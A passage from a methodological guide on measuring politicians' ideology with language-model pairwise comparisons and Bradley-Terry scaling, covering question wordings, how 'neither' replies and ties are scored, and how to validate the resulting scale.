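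The opposite instruction, never to question the comparison and always to name someone, risks producing an answer when no valid one exists. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics problems. They told nine models to abstain if no option was valid and that a wrong choice would lose points. On problems that a model had solved every time with the correct option present, it still picked a wrong option in 9% to 46% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5 did so in 10% of cases.

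The wording of the instruction made a large difference. When the prompt mentioned the penalty but not that every option might be wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option 31% of the time instead of 9%. Changing the size of the penalty had almost no effect. If models pick wrong options this often when they are free to abstain, a model that has to choose will presumably pick one whenever it has no good answer.

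The question of which of two conservative senators is more liberal usually has a good answer, so telling the model to name one might get it to give that answer. But if the model can't apply what it knows about the senators to "more liberal", or if their records don't clearly make either one more liberal, the name it gives will be arbitrary. Random picks would bring the two senators' Bradley-Terry scores closer together, while picks based on name order or fame could move them further apart.

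## Choosing a wording that works for every pair

Telling a model that it must name someone can remove the "neither" replies without removing their cause. A better question might remove both. For example, if Ted Cruz is more conservative than John Cornyn, a good wording should lead the model to that result, and it should work just as well for two liberal Democrats such as Ed Markey and Cory Booker.

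Nobody appears to have tried several wordings on the same pairs of politicians and counted the "neither" replies. For most wordings, researchers have only measured how well the finished scale agrees with other scales, which doesn't show how the model answered when both politicians were conservative.

### Reversing the question for one side

> Which senator is more conservative: Ted Cruz or John Cornyn?

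For Markey and Booker, the researcher asks who is more liberal rather than who is more conservative. Either adjective works for a pair from opposite parties, such as Cruz and Markey, because Wu and colleagues got almost the same scale with both adjectives.

This is the only remedy supported by direct evidence. It let Wu and colleagues build a scale that included the Republican pairs, although they don't report how much it reduced the "neither" replies.

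The main difficulty is that researchers have to know which side each politician is on before they ask. To avoid mismatched questions, Wu and colleagues chose the wording by party, which is usually but not always a good guide in the US Senate. On abortion, they asked ChatGPT which of two self-described pro-choice Republicans, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, was more pro-life, and which of two self-described pro-life Democrats, Bob Casey and Joe Manchin, was more pro-choice. These two mismatches did little harm among 5,151 pairs, and the finished scale still set all four senators apart from most of their parties.

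European parties are harder to sort into left and right. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists gave the Swedish People's Party of Finland 6.80 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). On the scale Di Leo and colleagues built from GPT-3.5's comparisons, it scored −3.28, well to the left. A researcher who relied on the experts would treat this party and a socialist party as a mixed pair, for which either adjective should work. But if GPT-3.5 classes both as left-wing, "more right-wing" is a mismatch for the pair.

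Existing data can also be wrong. The Manifesto Project, which scores parties on their election programmes, gave the Communist Party of Greece 70.59 on a scale from −100 (left) to 100 (right). Di Leo and colleagues suspect a typing mistake. Sorting parties automatically by that score would put the Communists on the right.

Texts without an author or party label are harder still. The researcher has to read each one and decide which side it is on, which is a rough version of the measurement the model was supposed to make. The adjective then gives the model a hint about what the researcher decided.

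Even with perfect sorting, the method assumes that the two adjectives are exact opposites and that both distinguish neighbouring politicians equally well. The second assumption is untested, so researchers should be careful about using such a scale to ask whether Republicans are more divided than Democrats. They can at least test the sorting by moving a few borderline politicians to the other side, repeating the affected questions and checking whether the scores change.

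### Asking every pair both ways

> Which senator is more conservative: Ted Cruz or John Cornyn?
>
> Which senator is more liberal: Ted Cruz or John Cornyn?

For every pair, the researcher asks both which politician is more conservative and which is more liberal, in separate conversations so that the first answer can't influence the second. If the more conservative politician counts as the winner, Cruz beats Cornyn when the model answers "Cruz" to the first question or "Cornyn" to the second.

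No one has to sort the politicians beforehand, and some biases cancel out. A model that always names the more famous senator would give Cruz and Cornyn one win each, which correctly shows that its answers contain no information about their ideology. This method requires twice as many questions, or 10,302 for the 102 senators.

The European study shows how much the second direction might add. Di Leo and colleagues built a separate scale from each direction, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 between the two, but did not combine them. Suppose that each scale consists of a stable part, common to both, and random errors of equal size. Under that assumption, the average of two scales that correlate at *r* should have a correlation of

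$$\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

with another average produced in the same way. This gives about 0.88 when *r* is 0.78, and about 0.96 when *r* is 0.92. Combining the two directions would therefore make the scores noticeably more stable. It wouldn't correct mistakes common to both directions, such as wrong information about a party in the model's training data.

Asking both ways doesn't prevent "neither" replies, because half of the questions about same-side pairs are still mismatched, but it lets researchers see where those replies occur. How they score the replies can greatly change the estimates. Suppose Cruz beats Cornyn on 9 of 10 "more conservative" questions, and all 10 "more liberal" questions produce "neither". If each "neither" counts as half a win for both men, Cruz has 14 wins out of 20, and his lead in the Bradley-Terry model shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.8.

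Leaving out the "neither" replies would keep the lead at 2.2. The model's replies would then, in effect, determine which wording suits each pair, and the researcher wouldn't have needed to sort the politicians.

### Naming the scale instead of a side

> On a line from most liberal to most conservative, which senator is further to the right: Ted Cruz or John Cornyn?

This question includes both ends of the scale and is only about relative position. "Further to the right" is meant to work like "further north". Dallas is further north than Houston, even though both cities are in the South.

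Replacing "liberal" and "conservative" with "left" and "right" probably doesn't change what the scale measures, at least for American politicians. When O'Hagan and Schein asked GPT-3.5 to score senators, the two pairs of terms produced almost identical responses. But with "libertarian/authoritarian" or "socialist/capitalist", the scores for one senator often fell into separate clusters, which suggests that the model interpreted the scale in different ways. The clusters often disappeared when the researchers added an informal explanation of the terms. A sentence describing the scale can therefore make scores more consistent, although this experiment didn't involve comparisons or "neither" replies.

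But "the right" is also the name of a political camp, so a model might respond that neither Markey nor Booker is on the right, just as ChatGPT responded that neither Republican was liberal. Mentioning both ends also doesn't guarantee that the direction of the question stops mattering. The prompt in the European study included "the Left" and "the Right" before the question of which party was "more right-wing", and reversing the question still changed the scores. "Closer to the conservative end" may be safer than "further to the right" because it's less likely to be read as a claim that someone belongs to a camp, but this is also untested.

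Another possibility is to keep the adjective that fits and replace "more" with "less":

> Which senator is less conservative: Ted Cruz or John Cornyn?

The right answer is Cornyn, as it would be for "more liberal", but this wording doesn't suggest that either man is a liberal. Wu and colleagues treated the two phrases as equivalent when they extracted names from ChatGPT's replies. But "less conservative" has the same drawback as reversing the question. It fits two Republicans but not two Democrats, so researchers still have to sort the politicians. Asking for the lower end of a scale may also reduce accuracy, as it did when Lehmann and colleagues asked small models about rivers and buildings.

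Asking which senator is "less conservative" would be most useful as a test. If a model answers "Cornyn" to that question but "neither" when asked who is "more liberal", it can identify the senator nearer the liberal end, so the phrase "more liberal" must be causing the "neither" answer.

### Asking about conduct or reputation

> Which senator is more likely to vote for stricter gun laws: Ted Cruz or John Cornyn?
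>
> Which senator do people see as more liberal: Ted Cruz or John Cornyn?

The first question compares two probabilities, and the second compares two reputations. Neither requires the model to call anyone a liberal.

There is some indirect evidence that questions about conduct work for pairs of Republicans. Among Republicans alone, the gun-control scores that Wu and colleagues built explained about 21% of the variation in the National Rifle Association's grades, while DW-NOMINATE explained almost none. ChatGPT must therefore have given informative answers about many Republican pairs. But no one has measured how the phrase "more likely to" affects "neither" replies.

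A question about one issue also produces a scale for that issue, not for ideology in general. The gun-control scores and the ideology scores correlated at −0.684 among Republicans and −0.570 among Democrats. The correlations are negative because supporters of gun control score high on one scale and conservatives score high on the other. Based on the squares of these correlations, the ideology scores account for less than half of the variation in gun-control scores within either party. To measure general ideology this way, researchers would need to ask about many issues and decide how to weight them.

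The choice of issue also matters because, if both senators are certain to vote against a bill, a model could reasonably reply that neither is likely to support it. Issues that divide members of the same party should lead to fewer such replies.

Asking about reputation keeps the focus on general ideology, but measures what people think of a politician. This may differ less than it appears from what the ordinary wording measures, because a model's answers already depend heavily on reputation. Wu and colleagues used the ordinary wording to produce ideology scores, then compared them with a scale based on campaign donations, a scale based on political activists' judgments, and DW-NOMINATE. The scores' *partial correlation*, which shows how closely two measures agree after accounting for the others, was 0.621 with the activists' judgments and 0.441 with DW-NOMINATE.

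Chuck Grassley, for example, ranks as the 48th most conservative senator on DW-NOMINATE but the 8th on the scale built from ChatGPT's answers. Wu and colleagues think differences like this reflect senators' public support for Donald Trump and his nominees. Di Leo and colleagues likewise conclude that GPT-3.5's scores are closer to parties' reputations than to their policies.

Asking how people see a politician may therefore describe more accurately what the model can measure. This wording is a poor choice for studying the gap between reputation and behaviour, or for politicians too obscure to have a reputation. Its effect on "neither" replies also hasn't been measured, even in Wu's study of federal agencies.

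### Forcing a choice between two labels

> Which senator is more liberal? Senator 1: Ted Cruz. Senator 2: John Cornyn. Reply with exactly "Senator 1" or "Senator 2".

Di Leo and colleagues used this format for European parties, with the labels "Party 1" and "Party 2".

The stronger models produced scales that agreed well with expert opinion. For 2009, the correlation with the Chapel Hill experts was 0.78 for GPT-3.5, 0.88 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.92 for GPT-4o. With two weaker models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, Di Leo and colleagues got correlations of only 0.39 and 0.24. These figures cover all parties together, so they could be high even if a model was bad at comparing parties on the same side.

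The format rules out "neither" for any model that follows the instruction, but no study has tested whether the names that replace it are right for mismatched pairs. The risk of a wrong answer is greatest when two parties really are tied. The version of the Bradley-Terry model in the Di Leo and colleagues study records each comparison as 1 or 0, with no value for a tie.

Di Leo and colleagues kept only the most common of seven answers, which also hides which pairs are close. A party that wins four times out of seven gets the same credit as one that wins all seven. Researchers can avoid this by putting all seven answers into the Bradley-Terry model.

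The model's confidence is not a reliable substitute for a tie answer. On average, GPT-3.5 gave its chosen label a probability of 99.97%, which Di Leo and colleagues suspect is too high. If that figure were accurate, repeated runs should almost never disagree, yet agreement across the seven runs was 93.23%.

Some models don't follow the instruction. Falcon 7B answered "Party 1" every time, and OLMo didn't keep to the permitted replies, so the researchers couldn't build a scale from either. Llama 3.1 sometimes explained its reasoning instead of giving just a label. When asked which party was more right-wing, it once replied that Party 1, the Swedish Left Party, was "more left-wing". The researchers counted this as a win for Party 2, but a program that only looked for a label would have recorded Party 1 by mistake.

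When Di Leo and colleagues added four example comparisons with their correct answers to the prompt, the model's correlation with the experts in 2009 fell from 0.78 to 0.44.

### Rating each politician separately

> On a scale from 0 (extremely liberal) to 100 (extremely conservative), where does Ted Cruz stand? Reply with a number.

The researcher then asks the same question about Cornyn and compares the numbers. Every politician gets the same wording, nobody has to sort them first, and 102 senators require only 102 questions. The model can't answer "neither", because the question doesn't ask for a comparison. It can still refuse to give a rating, and researchers haven't compared how often that happens with how often models answer "neither".

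In a variant, O'Hagan and Schein had GPT-3.5 score a whole list of senators in one reply. They call this *self-anchoring*, because the model can take its earlier scores into account when it gives each new one. They set zero as the midpoint but no upper or lower limit, so the scores sometimes ran from −5 to 5 and sometimes from −10 to 10. To make the runs comparable, they rescaled each one to the same average and spread.

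Researchers can also ask models to rate what politicians write. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) took 100 tweets from each of 98 senators and asked several models to place each tweet between 0 (extremely left) and 100 (extremely right). They averaged the ratings of each senator's tweets to get the senator's position. For the best models, these positions had correlations above 0.90 with scores based on roll-call votes.

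This approach suits obscure politicians because it works even if the model knows nothing about them. It is also cheap. GPT-4's ratings of a separate set of 900 tweets cost $1.50, while human ratings cost £1,626. But the results depend on what politicians choose to write about, and Le Mens and Gallego warn researchers to recheck the method for each new use.

Their prompt also told the models to answer "NA" if a text had no political content. This is better than allowing an open-ended "neither", because the researcher knows what "NA" means.

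Ratings can leave many politicians tied because models tend to reuse a few numbers. According to Licht and colleagues, models asked for a score from 0 to 100 often choose multiples of 5 or 10. If a model rated all 54 Republicans between 50 and 100 in steps of 5, they would share only 11 values. Averaging ratings over many texts or differently ordered lists can break some of these ties.

Another solution is to use the probabilities behind the rating. If a model gives a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8, the weighted average is 7.4. Licht and colleagues compared such averages with pairwise comparisons on three collections of texts: survey answers about immigration, campaign advertisements, and statements in congressional hearings. They measured how well each method reproduced scores based on human comparisons. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-72B with five examples in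 the prompt:

| What the researchers measured | Rank correlation: pairs | Rank correlation: ratings | Typical error: pairs | Typical error: ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Negativity of advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding in hearings | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The weighted ratings ordered the texts better in all three cases. Pairwise comparison had smaller errors in two of them, so it may still be preferable when the distances between items matter. However, the human scores came from a Bradley-Terry model, which may have given pairwise comparison an advantage on distances.

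Weighted ratings aren't always available, because OpenAI's interface lists only the 20 most probable continuations. For more than 90% of the texts, the list was missing at least one of GPT-4o's nine possible scores. Weighting also makes little difference when a model is nearly certain of one number, as Llama-3.3-70B often was. None of the three collections includes ratings of ideology or of named people, so we can't tell from these results which method would be better for Cruz and Cornyn.

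### A procedure for choosing

1. **Decide what the scale should measure.** Ask about conduct if the subject is a particular issue, and about perception if it is reputation. Don't choose either wording just to avoid "neither" replies.

2. **Decide whether pairs are necessary.** If the model knows little about the politicians, use their texts. If only a rough order is needed, or the model's probabilities are available, try ratings first. Pairwise comparison is more attractive when small differences within a party matter.

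3. **Write a question that names the whole scale, and its reverse.** For example, ask which senator is closer to the conservative end of a line from liberal to conservative, then which is closer to the liberal end.

4. **Run a pilot on same-side pairs from both ends of the scale.** Draw 100 pairs of conservatives and 100 pairs of liberals at random. Ask about each pair in both directions and with the names in both orders, which makes 800 questions. Let the model reply freely, even if the full study will use fixed labels, because labels would hide the objections that the pilot is meant to find.

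5. **Count the "neither" replies separately for each end and each direction.** An overall average could hide a problem that affects only conservatives asked about the liberal end. Even a count of zero leaves some doubt. If none of 100 randomly chosen pairs produces a "neither" reply, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or roughly 43 of the Senate's 1,431 Republican pairs.

6. **Choose the simplest wording that passes.** If the model answers in both directions and its answers agree, use one direction for every pair. If it fails only on mismatched questions, reverse the question by side when the sides are clear, and ask both ways when they aren't. If it fails in both directions, use ratings.

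7. **Add fixed labels last.** Repeat the pilot with the labels and compare the choices with the names in the free replies. If they often differ, or if the labels produce confident choices for pairs that the model had called level, keep the free replies for the full study.

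## Scoring the replies and checking the scale

Some replies may name neither politician, whichever wording researchers choose. The Bradley-Terry model takes wins and losses as input, so researchers must decide how to score these replies. A poor choice can shrink the distances between members of one party by more than two thirds, and the usual check on the finished scale may barely show it.

### Four kinds of non-answer

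A reply can fail to name a politician for several reasons. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | Example | What it implies about the two positions | Suggested scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Neither" reply | "Neither senator is liberal. Both are conservative Republicans." | Both are on the conservative side, in either order | Ask again with another wording |
| True tie | "Their records are about equally liberal." | They are close together | Half a win each |
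| Lack of knowledge | "I don't have enough information about these two legislators." | Nothing | Leave out and report the number |
| Refusal | "I can't judge politicians' personal views." | Nothing | Ask again, then leave out |

Only a true tie is evidence that two politicians are close together. A model could reply "neither" for any two conservatives, however far apart they are.

Replies that reflect a lack of knowledge are the hardest to count, because a model may name someone anyway. Wu and colleagues mention the problem of obscure legislators, and Wu points out that language models, unlike experts, can't directly say how unsure they are. When a model is guessing about two little-known politicians, the only sign may be that its answer changes between runs or when the names are swapped.

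Some evaluation platforms already distinguish between the ways of not picking a side. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a platform where people watch two AI agents attempt the same computer task and judge the results. A judge can pick a side, declare a tie, declare both results unacceptable or abstain. "Both unacceptable" resembles "neither is liberal" because both are judgments of each item against a standard, not against the other item. The platform records "both unacceptable" separately but scores it as a tie, although one unacceptable result may be much worse than the other.

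A reply can also object to the question and still answer it, as in "Neither is a liberal, though Cornyn is slightly less conservative than Cruz." This comparison is usable, but a program that discards replies containing the word "neither" would lose it.

### Getting a name out of a paragraph

Wu and colleagues used a second prompt to extract names from ChatGPT's replies. This prompt counted "less conservative" as "more liberal", which is correct for any two senators placed on a single line from liberal to conservative. It also allowed the answer "Tie" but had no separate code for "neither is liberal", so a reply of that kind could easily have been scored as a tie.

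The prompt had another rule for replies that called one senator "more moderate", which was to return the other senator. This works for two Democrats when the question is who is more liberal, and for two Republicans when the question is who is more conservative. In both cases the less moderate senator is the right answer. It doesn't always work for a Democrat and a Republican, as these invented replies show:

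| Question | Reply | Name under the rule | Correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is more liberal, Manchin or Markey? | Manchin is more moderate | Markey | Markey |
| Who is more conservative, Collins or Cruz? | Collins is more moderate | Cruz | Cruz |
| Who is more liberal, Collins or Markey? | Collins is more moderate | Markey | Markey |
| Who is more liberal, Manchin or Cruz? | Manchin is more moderate | **Cruz** | Manchin |
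| Who is more liberal, Collins or Cruz? | Collins is more moderate | **Cruz** | Collins |

In the fourth row, the rule scores Ted Cruz as more liberal than Joe Manchin. With the "more liberal" wording, this error can only move moderate Democrats to the right, because the rule scores a mixed pair correctly when the moderate is the Republican. The error might have helped place Manchin to the right of Susan Collins on the finished scale, but the party activists surveyed in 2016 put him there too, so he might have landed there without it. Nobody has reported how often ChatGPT used the word "moderate" for mixed pairs.

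The case in the last row didn't arise in the 2023 study, which asked about two Republicans only with "more conservative". It would matter to anyone who copies the rule but asks with both "more liberal" and "more conservative", because half of the same-party questions would then use the wrong adjective for the rule.

A safer extraction prompt would ask about the comparison and the objection separately:

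> 1. Which senator, if either, does this reply place closer to the liberal end? Give the name, "equal", "only says who is more moderate" or "not stated".
> 2. Does the reply contain a statement that neither senator is liberal, a statement that information is missing, a refusal to judge, or none of these?

The researcher can then convert "more moderate" to "more liberal" if both politicians are conservatives, and to "more conservative" if both are liberals. If the pair has one of each, it's better to ask the model again.

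A language model does the extraction, so its work needs to be checked. Two people could each code the same 200 randomly chosen replies, plus extra replies from the same-party pairs, and compare their codes with each other and with the model's. Kovuru and Jannu similarly assign a random share of their comparisons to three judges instead of one to measure how often judges agree.

### What half a win costs

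When two senators tied, Wu and colleagues gave each half a win, and Wu did the same with federal agencies. *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, the guide to a software package for these models, calls this common shortcut "crude but simple". In the guide's examples, its results are very similar to those of more sophisticated methods after a simple rescaling.

Rescaling multiplies every distance by the same number, so it can correct the scale only if ties have shrunk all the distances about equally. "Neither" replies to the "more liberal" question would shrink the distances between Republicans but not those between Democrats.

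Suppose that Cruz would come out as more conservative than John Cornyn in 9 of 10 replies. The difference between their scores should be ln 9, or about 2.20. Now suppose that 6 of the 10 replies become "neither", and the other 4 keep the ratio of 9 to 1, which gives an average of 3.6 wins for Cruz and 0.4 for Cornyn. Half-wins add 3 to each side, for a total of 6.6 to 3.4. The estimated difference is

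$$\ln\frac{6.6}{3.4}\approx 0.66$$

so the two men appear less than a third as far apart as they should. More generally, if *q* is the share of "neither" replies and *p* is Cruz's share of the others, the estimate from this pair alone is

$$\ln\frac{(1-q)\,p+q/2}{(1-q)(1-p)+q/2}$$

With *p* at 0.9, the formula gives:

| Share of "neither" replies | Wins out of 10, counting halves | Estimated difference |
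|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 to 1.0 | 2.20 |
| 10% | 8.6 to 1.4 | 1.82 |
| 30% | 7.8 to 2.2 | 1.27 |
| 60% | 6.6 to 3.4 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 5.4 to 4.6 | 0.16 |

Even one "neither" in ten replies noticeably changes the odds, because a lopsided result depends on the loser having very few wins. Raising the loser's wins from 1 to 1.4 changes the odds more than lowering the winner's from 9 to 8.6.

Half-wins can change the order of politicians as well as the distances between them. For example, two Republican senators might have identical records against Democrats. Against other Republicans, the first, who is moderately conservative, always gets a direct answer and is rated more conservative 60% of the time. The second is further right and is rated more conservative in 80% of direct answers, but 70% of the replies are "neither". The second senator's total is then 24% from real wins plus 35% from half-wins,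 or 59%, which places the more conservative senator to the left of the other.

Nobody knows whether "neither" replies are more common for the most conservative senators. If they are, scoring them as half-wins would pull those senators towards the middle of their party.

### Leaving the replies out

Dropping the six "neither" replies keeps the expected ratio between Cruz and Cornyn at 9 to 1, which restores the difference of 2.20 on average. The estimate is less certain because only four replies remain. Cruz would win all four about 66% of the time, and the plain formula would then have no finite answer for this pair on its own.

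Dropping is also accurate only if "neither" is unrelated to who would have won. Take 100 replies that would have gone 90 to 10 in Cruz's favour, 60 of which become "neither". What remains depends on which ones they replace:

- If they replace 54 of Cruz's wins and 6 of Cornyn's, 36 to 4 remains and the difference is still 2.20.
- If they replace 60 of Cruz's wins and none of Cornyn's, 30 to 10 remains and the difference falls to 1.10.
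- If they replace 52 of Cruz's wins and 8 of Cornyn's, 38 to 2 remains and the difference rises to 2.94.

A researcher can check for this problem by re-asking about the pairs that sometimes got "neither", using the matching wording, "more conservative". If Cruz wins about as often with that wording as he did in the replies that named someone, leaving out the "neither" replies has probably done little harm. The test isn't perfect, because the two adjectives could produce different win rates for other reasons.

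If every pair of Republicans gets "neither", dropping those replies leaves each Republican with only comparisons against Democrats. The Bradley-Terry model has finite estimates only when a chain of wins leads from each politician to every other, and if Republicans lose every comparison with Democrats, no chain leads from a Republican to a Democrat. Software can add a penalty to keep the scores finite, but the penalty contains no information about the Republicans, so it can't put them in order.

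Some evidence from another field suggests that ties deserve less weight than they usually get. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three collections of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' responses to the same request and choose the better one or call a draw. Roughly 30 to 40% of the votes were draws. Ignoring draws when updating the models' ratings improved the ratings' predictions of later votes, including draws, by 0.5 to 3% on average, depending on the rating system (1.1% for the Bradley-Terry version). Removing the same number of votes at random had almost no effect.

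Tang and colleagues also found that draws had little to do with how close the two models' ratings were. Draws were about 37% more likely for the easiest requests than for others, and about 35% more likely for the most objective ones, presumably because both models got those right. This shows that a non-answer can depend more on the question than on how close the items are, even when the judge can choose a draw. But the gains in prediction are small, and the judges were people comparing chatbots, so the findings don't settle how to score politicians.

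### Giving non-answers their own part of the model

The statistician Roger Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry model in 1970 to include ties. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, explain how it works. Each item has a positive strength α, which is *e* raised to the power of its Bradley-Terry score. The three possible results have probabilities in these proportions:

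$$i\text{ wins}:\ j\text{ wins}:\ \text{tie}\;=\;\alpha_i:\alpha_j:\delta\sqrt{\alpha_i\alpha_j}$$

The number δ determines how common ties are. Two equal items tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), and items further apart tie less often.

This model solves the problem for Cruz and Cornyn taken alone. Strengths of 9 and 1 with δ equal to 5 give the proportions 9 to 1 to 15, so 60% of the replies are ties, the rest divide 9 to 1, and the difference stays at 2.20.

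But the same δ normally applies to every pair, so it has to be small if ties are rare in the rest of the Senate. If δ were 0.2, for example, two equal senators would tie only about 9% of the time. The many "neither" replies about Cruz and Cornyn would then count as evidence that the two are close, and the difference estimated from this pair's replies would be about 0.73, hardly better than the 0.66 from half-wins.

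Davidson's model doesn't improve the order either. Firth and colleagues note that when every pair of items is compared equally often, the model always ranks items by their wins plus half their ties, so the Republican with 59% would still end up to the left of the one with 60%.

A newer approach separates the decision to name a winner from the choice of winner. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, had language models compare pairs of texts, such as cover letters, and list the features on which they differed. A model might mention education for one pair and leave it out for the next. Their statistical model first gives the probability that the language model mentions a feature, then the probability that the first text wins on it. Applied to senators, the two steps would be:

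$$P(\text{names someone})=\sigma\big(f(\Delta)+\gamma\big)$$

$$P(\text{first senator wins, if it names someone})=\sigma(\Delta+\beta)$$

Here Δ is the difference between the two scores, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. The function *f* increases with the size of the difference, so the language model is more likely to name someone when the two senators' scores are far apart. The number γ measures the model's general tendency to name someone, and β measures its tendency to pick whichever senator comes first.

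The method's advantage over Davidson's model is that a more general version lets γ vary with features of the comparison. Researchers could estimate one value for pairs of Republicans compared using "more liberal" and another for all other comparisons. A high rate of "neither" replies in the first group would then lower γ for that group instead of moving those Republicans closer together on the scale.

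The model still treats non-answers within a group as a sign of closeness, so if "neither" is most common for the most conservative pairs, the model will place those senators too close together. Researchers can avoid this by removing *f*, but then the non-answers don't affect the scores at all. Arnaudo and colleagues tested their method on cover letters and online debates, and using it for "neither" replies about politicians would be new.

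For most projects, asking again with better wording is simpler than using any of these models. If only a few non-answers remain, researchers can score them first as half-wins and then as missing, and see whether any conclusion changes.

### Why a high correlation can miss the fault

Researchers usually check a new scale by correlating it with an established one. A correlation across a whole legislature is a weak test of whether the scale orders politicians correctly within a party. Suppose six politicians have the true positions in the first row, and a scale built from bad data gives the estimates in one of the other rows.

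| | Left-hand party | Right-hand party | Overall correlation with true positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | −3, −2, −1 | 1, 2, 3 | |
| No order on the right | −3, −2, −1 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.96 |
| Order on the right reversed | −3, −2, −1 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.86 |
| Distances on the right reduced to 30% | −3, −2, −1 | 1.7, 2, 2.3 | 0.98 |

In the second row, the scale contains no information about who is further right within the right-hand party. The correlation is still about 0.96 because the large gap between the parties accounts for most of the variation, and the scale gets that gap right. Comparing ranks instead of scores doesn't help much, since the rank correlation is 0.94.

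Calculating the correlation separately for each party reveals the first two faults. The right-hand party's correlation can't be calculated if all its politicians get the same estimate, and it is −1 if their order is reversed.

The last row is more troublesome because the distances on the right shrink by about as much as they did with the half-wins for Cruz and Cornyn, yet the correlation within each party is 1. Correlation doesn't depend on the size of the units, so it can't show that one party's scores have been squeezed together. To find this fault, researchers have to compare how widely each party's scores spread under different wordings or scoring rules. This check matters most for claims that one party is more divided than the other.

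The correlations between the ChatGPT scale and DW-NOMINATE follow the pattern that these examples would lead one to expect:

| Senators | Correlation with DW-NOMINATE | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.967 | 94% |
| Democrats | 0.838 | 70% |
| Republicans | 0.649 | 42% |

The low Republican figure is weak evidence of a problem caused by "neither" replies. Wu and colleagues had already switched to asking which senator was "more conservative" for these pairs, so few such replies may have remained. They also discuss other causes, such as the apparent influence of senators' support for Donald Trump on ChatGPT's answers, which would make the two scales differ even if every comparison had a clear winner.

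The same amount of error also lowers a correlation more when a group's true positions are close together. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation with the true positions is about 0.89 when those positions have a standard deviation of 1, but about 0.71 when they have a standard deviation of 0.5. Some of the difference between the parties could therefore come from how spread out their members' positions are.

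O'Hagan and Schein also compared GPT-3.5's direct scores with two other scales. The overall correlation was 0.94 with a scale based on campaign donations and 0.88 with one based on the text of speeches. Within parties, the correlation was weakest for Republicans on the speech-based scale. So a method that can't produce a "neither" reply can also have trouble matching other scales among Republicans.

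Measures based on votes, donations and surveys, which don't involve a language model, all separate Democrats from Republicans, but they too agree only modestly about who is more extreme within a party. If a model's scale agrees poorly with them within a party, that is a reason to read the replies, but it doesn't by itself show what went wrong.

Comparing several language models has a similar weakness. Wu built scales of federal agencies from three models, and the correlations between them were 0.87 to 0.92. All three used the wording "more liberal" and the same half-win rule. If that combination pushed conservative agencies together, it could have done so in all three scales, and the scales would still be highly correlated.

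### What the 0.997 check covered

Wu and colleagues tested whether the choice of adjective mattered by replacing "more liberal" with "more conservative" for pairs of one Democrat and one Republican. The rebuilt scale had a correlation of 0.997 with the original.

The check did not include questions about which of two Republicans was more liberal, so the result would still have been 0.997 if ChatGPT had replied "neither" to every such question. The figure is also a correlation across the whole Senate, so the gap between the parties would have kept it high even if some senators had swapped places with those ranked next to them.

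Reversing the question for the same-party pairs as well would take 7,677 questions over three runs, about half as many as the original study.

### Two adjectives by two orders

A fuller test asks about every pair with both adjectives and with the names in both orders. For 5,151 pairs, this makes 20,604 prompts:

| Pair | Pairs | Prompts | Prompts with mismatched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Democrats | 1,128 | 4,512 | 2,256 ("more conservative") |
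| One from each party | 2,592 | 10,368 | None |
| Two Republicans | 1,431 | 5,724 | 2,862 ("more liberal") |

At the GPT-6 Luna batch price mentioned earlier, the whole test would cost about 16 cents. Free-form replies and the extraction prompt would add to that, but cost is no longer a good reason to test only mixed pairs.

The four answers about a pair can show what kind of problem it has. For Cruz and Cornyn, some of the possible patterns are:

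| More conservative: Cruz or Cornyn? | More conservative: Cornyn or Cruz? | More liberal: Cruz or Cornyn? | More liberal: Cornyn or Cruz? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz | Cruz | Cornyn | Cornyn | Consistent comparison |
| Cruz | Cornyn | Cruz | Cornyn | Picks the first name |
| Cruz | Cruz | Cruz | Cruz | Ignores the adjective |
| Cruz | Cruz | Neither | Neither | Rejects the mismatched wording |

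Researchers should report two rates for each group of pairs. The first is the "neither" rate, separately for each adjective. Suppose 60% of the "more liberal" questions about two Republicans got "neither" and no other question did. Those 1,717 replies would be only 8% of all 20,604. If a paper reported only the overall rate, a serious problem in one group would look like a minor one across all groups.

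The second is the *contradiction rate*. A pair counts as contradictory across adjectives if the model names the same senator as both more liberal and more conservative, with the names in the same order. It counts as contradictory across orders if the model names a different senator when the order is swapped. Only pairs with a name in both replies can count, so a model could get a low rate by answering "neither" to every difficult question. For this reason, the number of usable pairs should be reported next to the rate.

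Some contradictions come from chance. At a temperature of 1, a model might name Cruz as more conservative with probability *p*. Two independent answers to the same question then disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 0.9 and 37.5% when it is 0.75. A contradiction rate of 20% could therefore reflect a large effect of wording or none.

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so researchers can repeat some identical questions and measure how often the answers disagree. If answers conflict in 30% of Republican pairs when the adjective is reversed but in only 18% when the question is repeated, the adjective is having an effect. If a model's probabilities are available, researchers can skip the repeats and measure how far the probabilities move when the adjective changes. Licht and colleagues recorded the probability of each choice as well as the choice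 itself.

The replies can then produce two scales, one from the "more liberal" prompts and one from the "more conservative" prompts, both running in the same direction. Researchers should compare them within each party in two ways:

1. **Correlation.** A low figure among Republicans, compared with the figure from repeated runs, means that the two adjectives put them in different orders. Combining the answers would then mix two different measurements.
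2. **Spread.** If the order is the same but Republicans are twice as far apart on one scale as on the other, relative to Democrats, the wording is stretching or squeezing the distances. The order is still usable, but the comparison of how divided the two parties are isn't.

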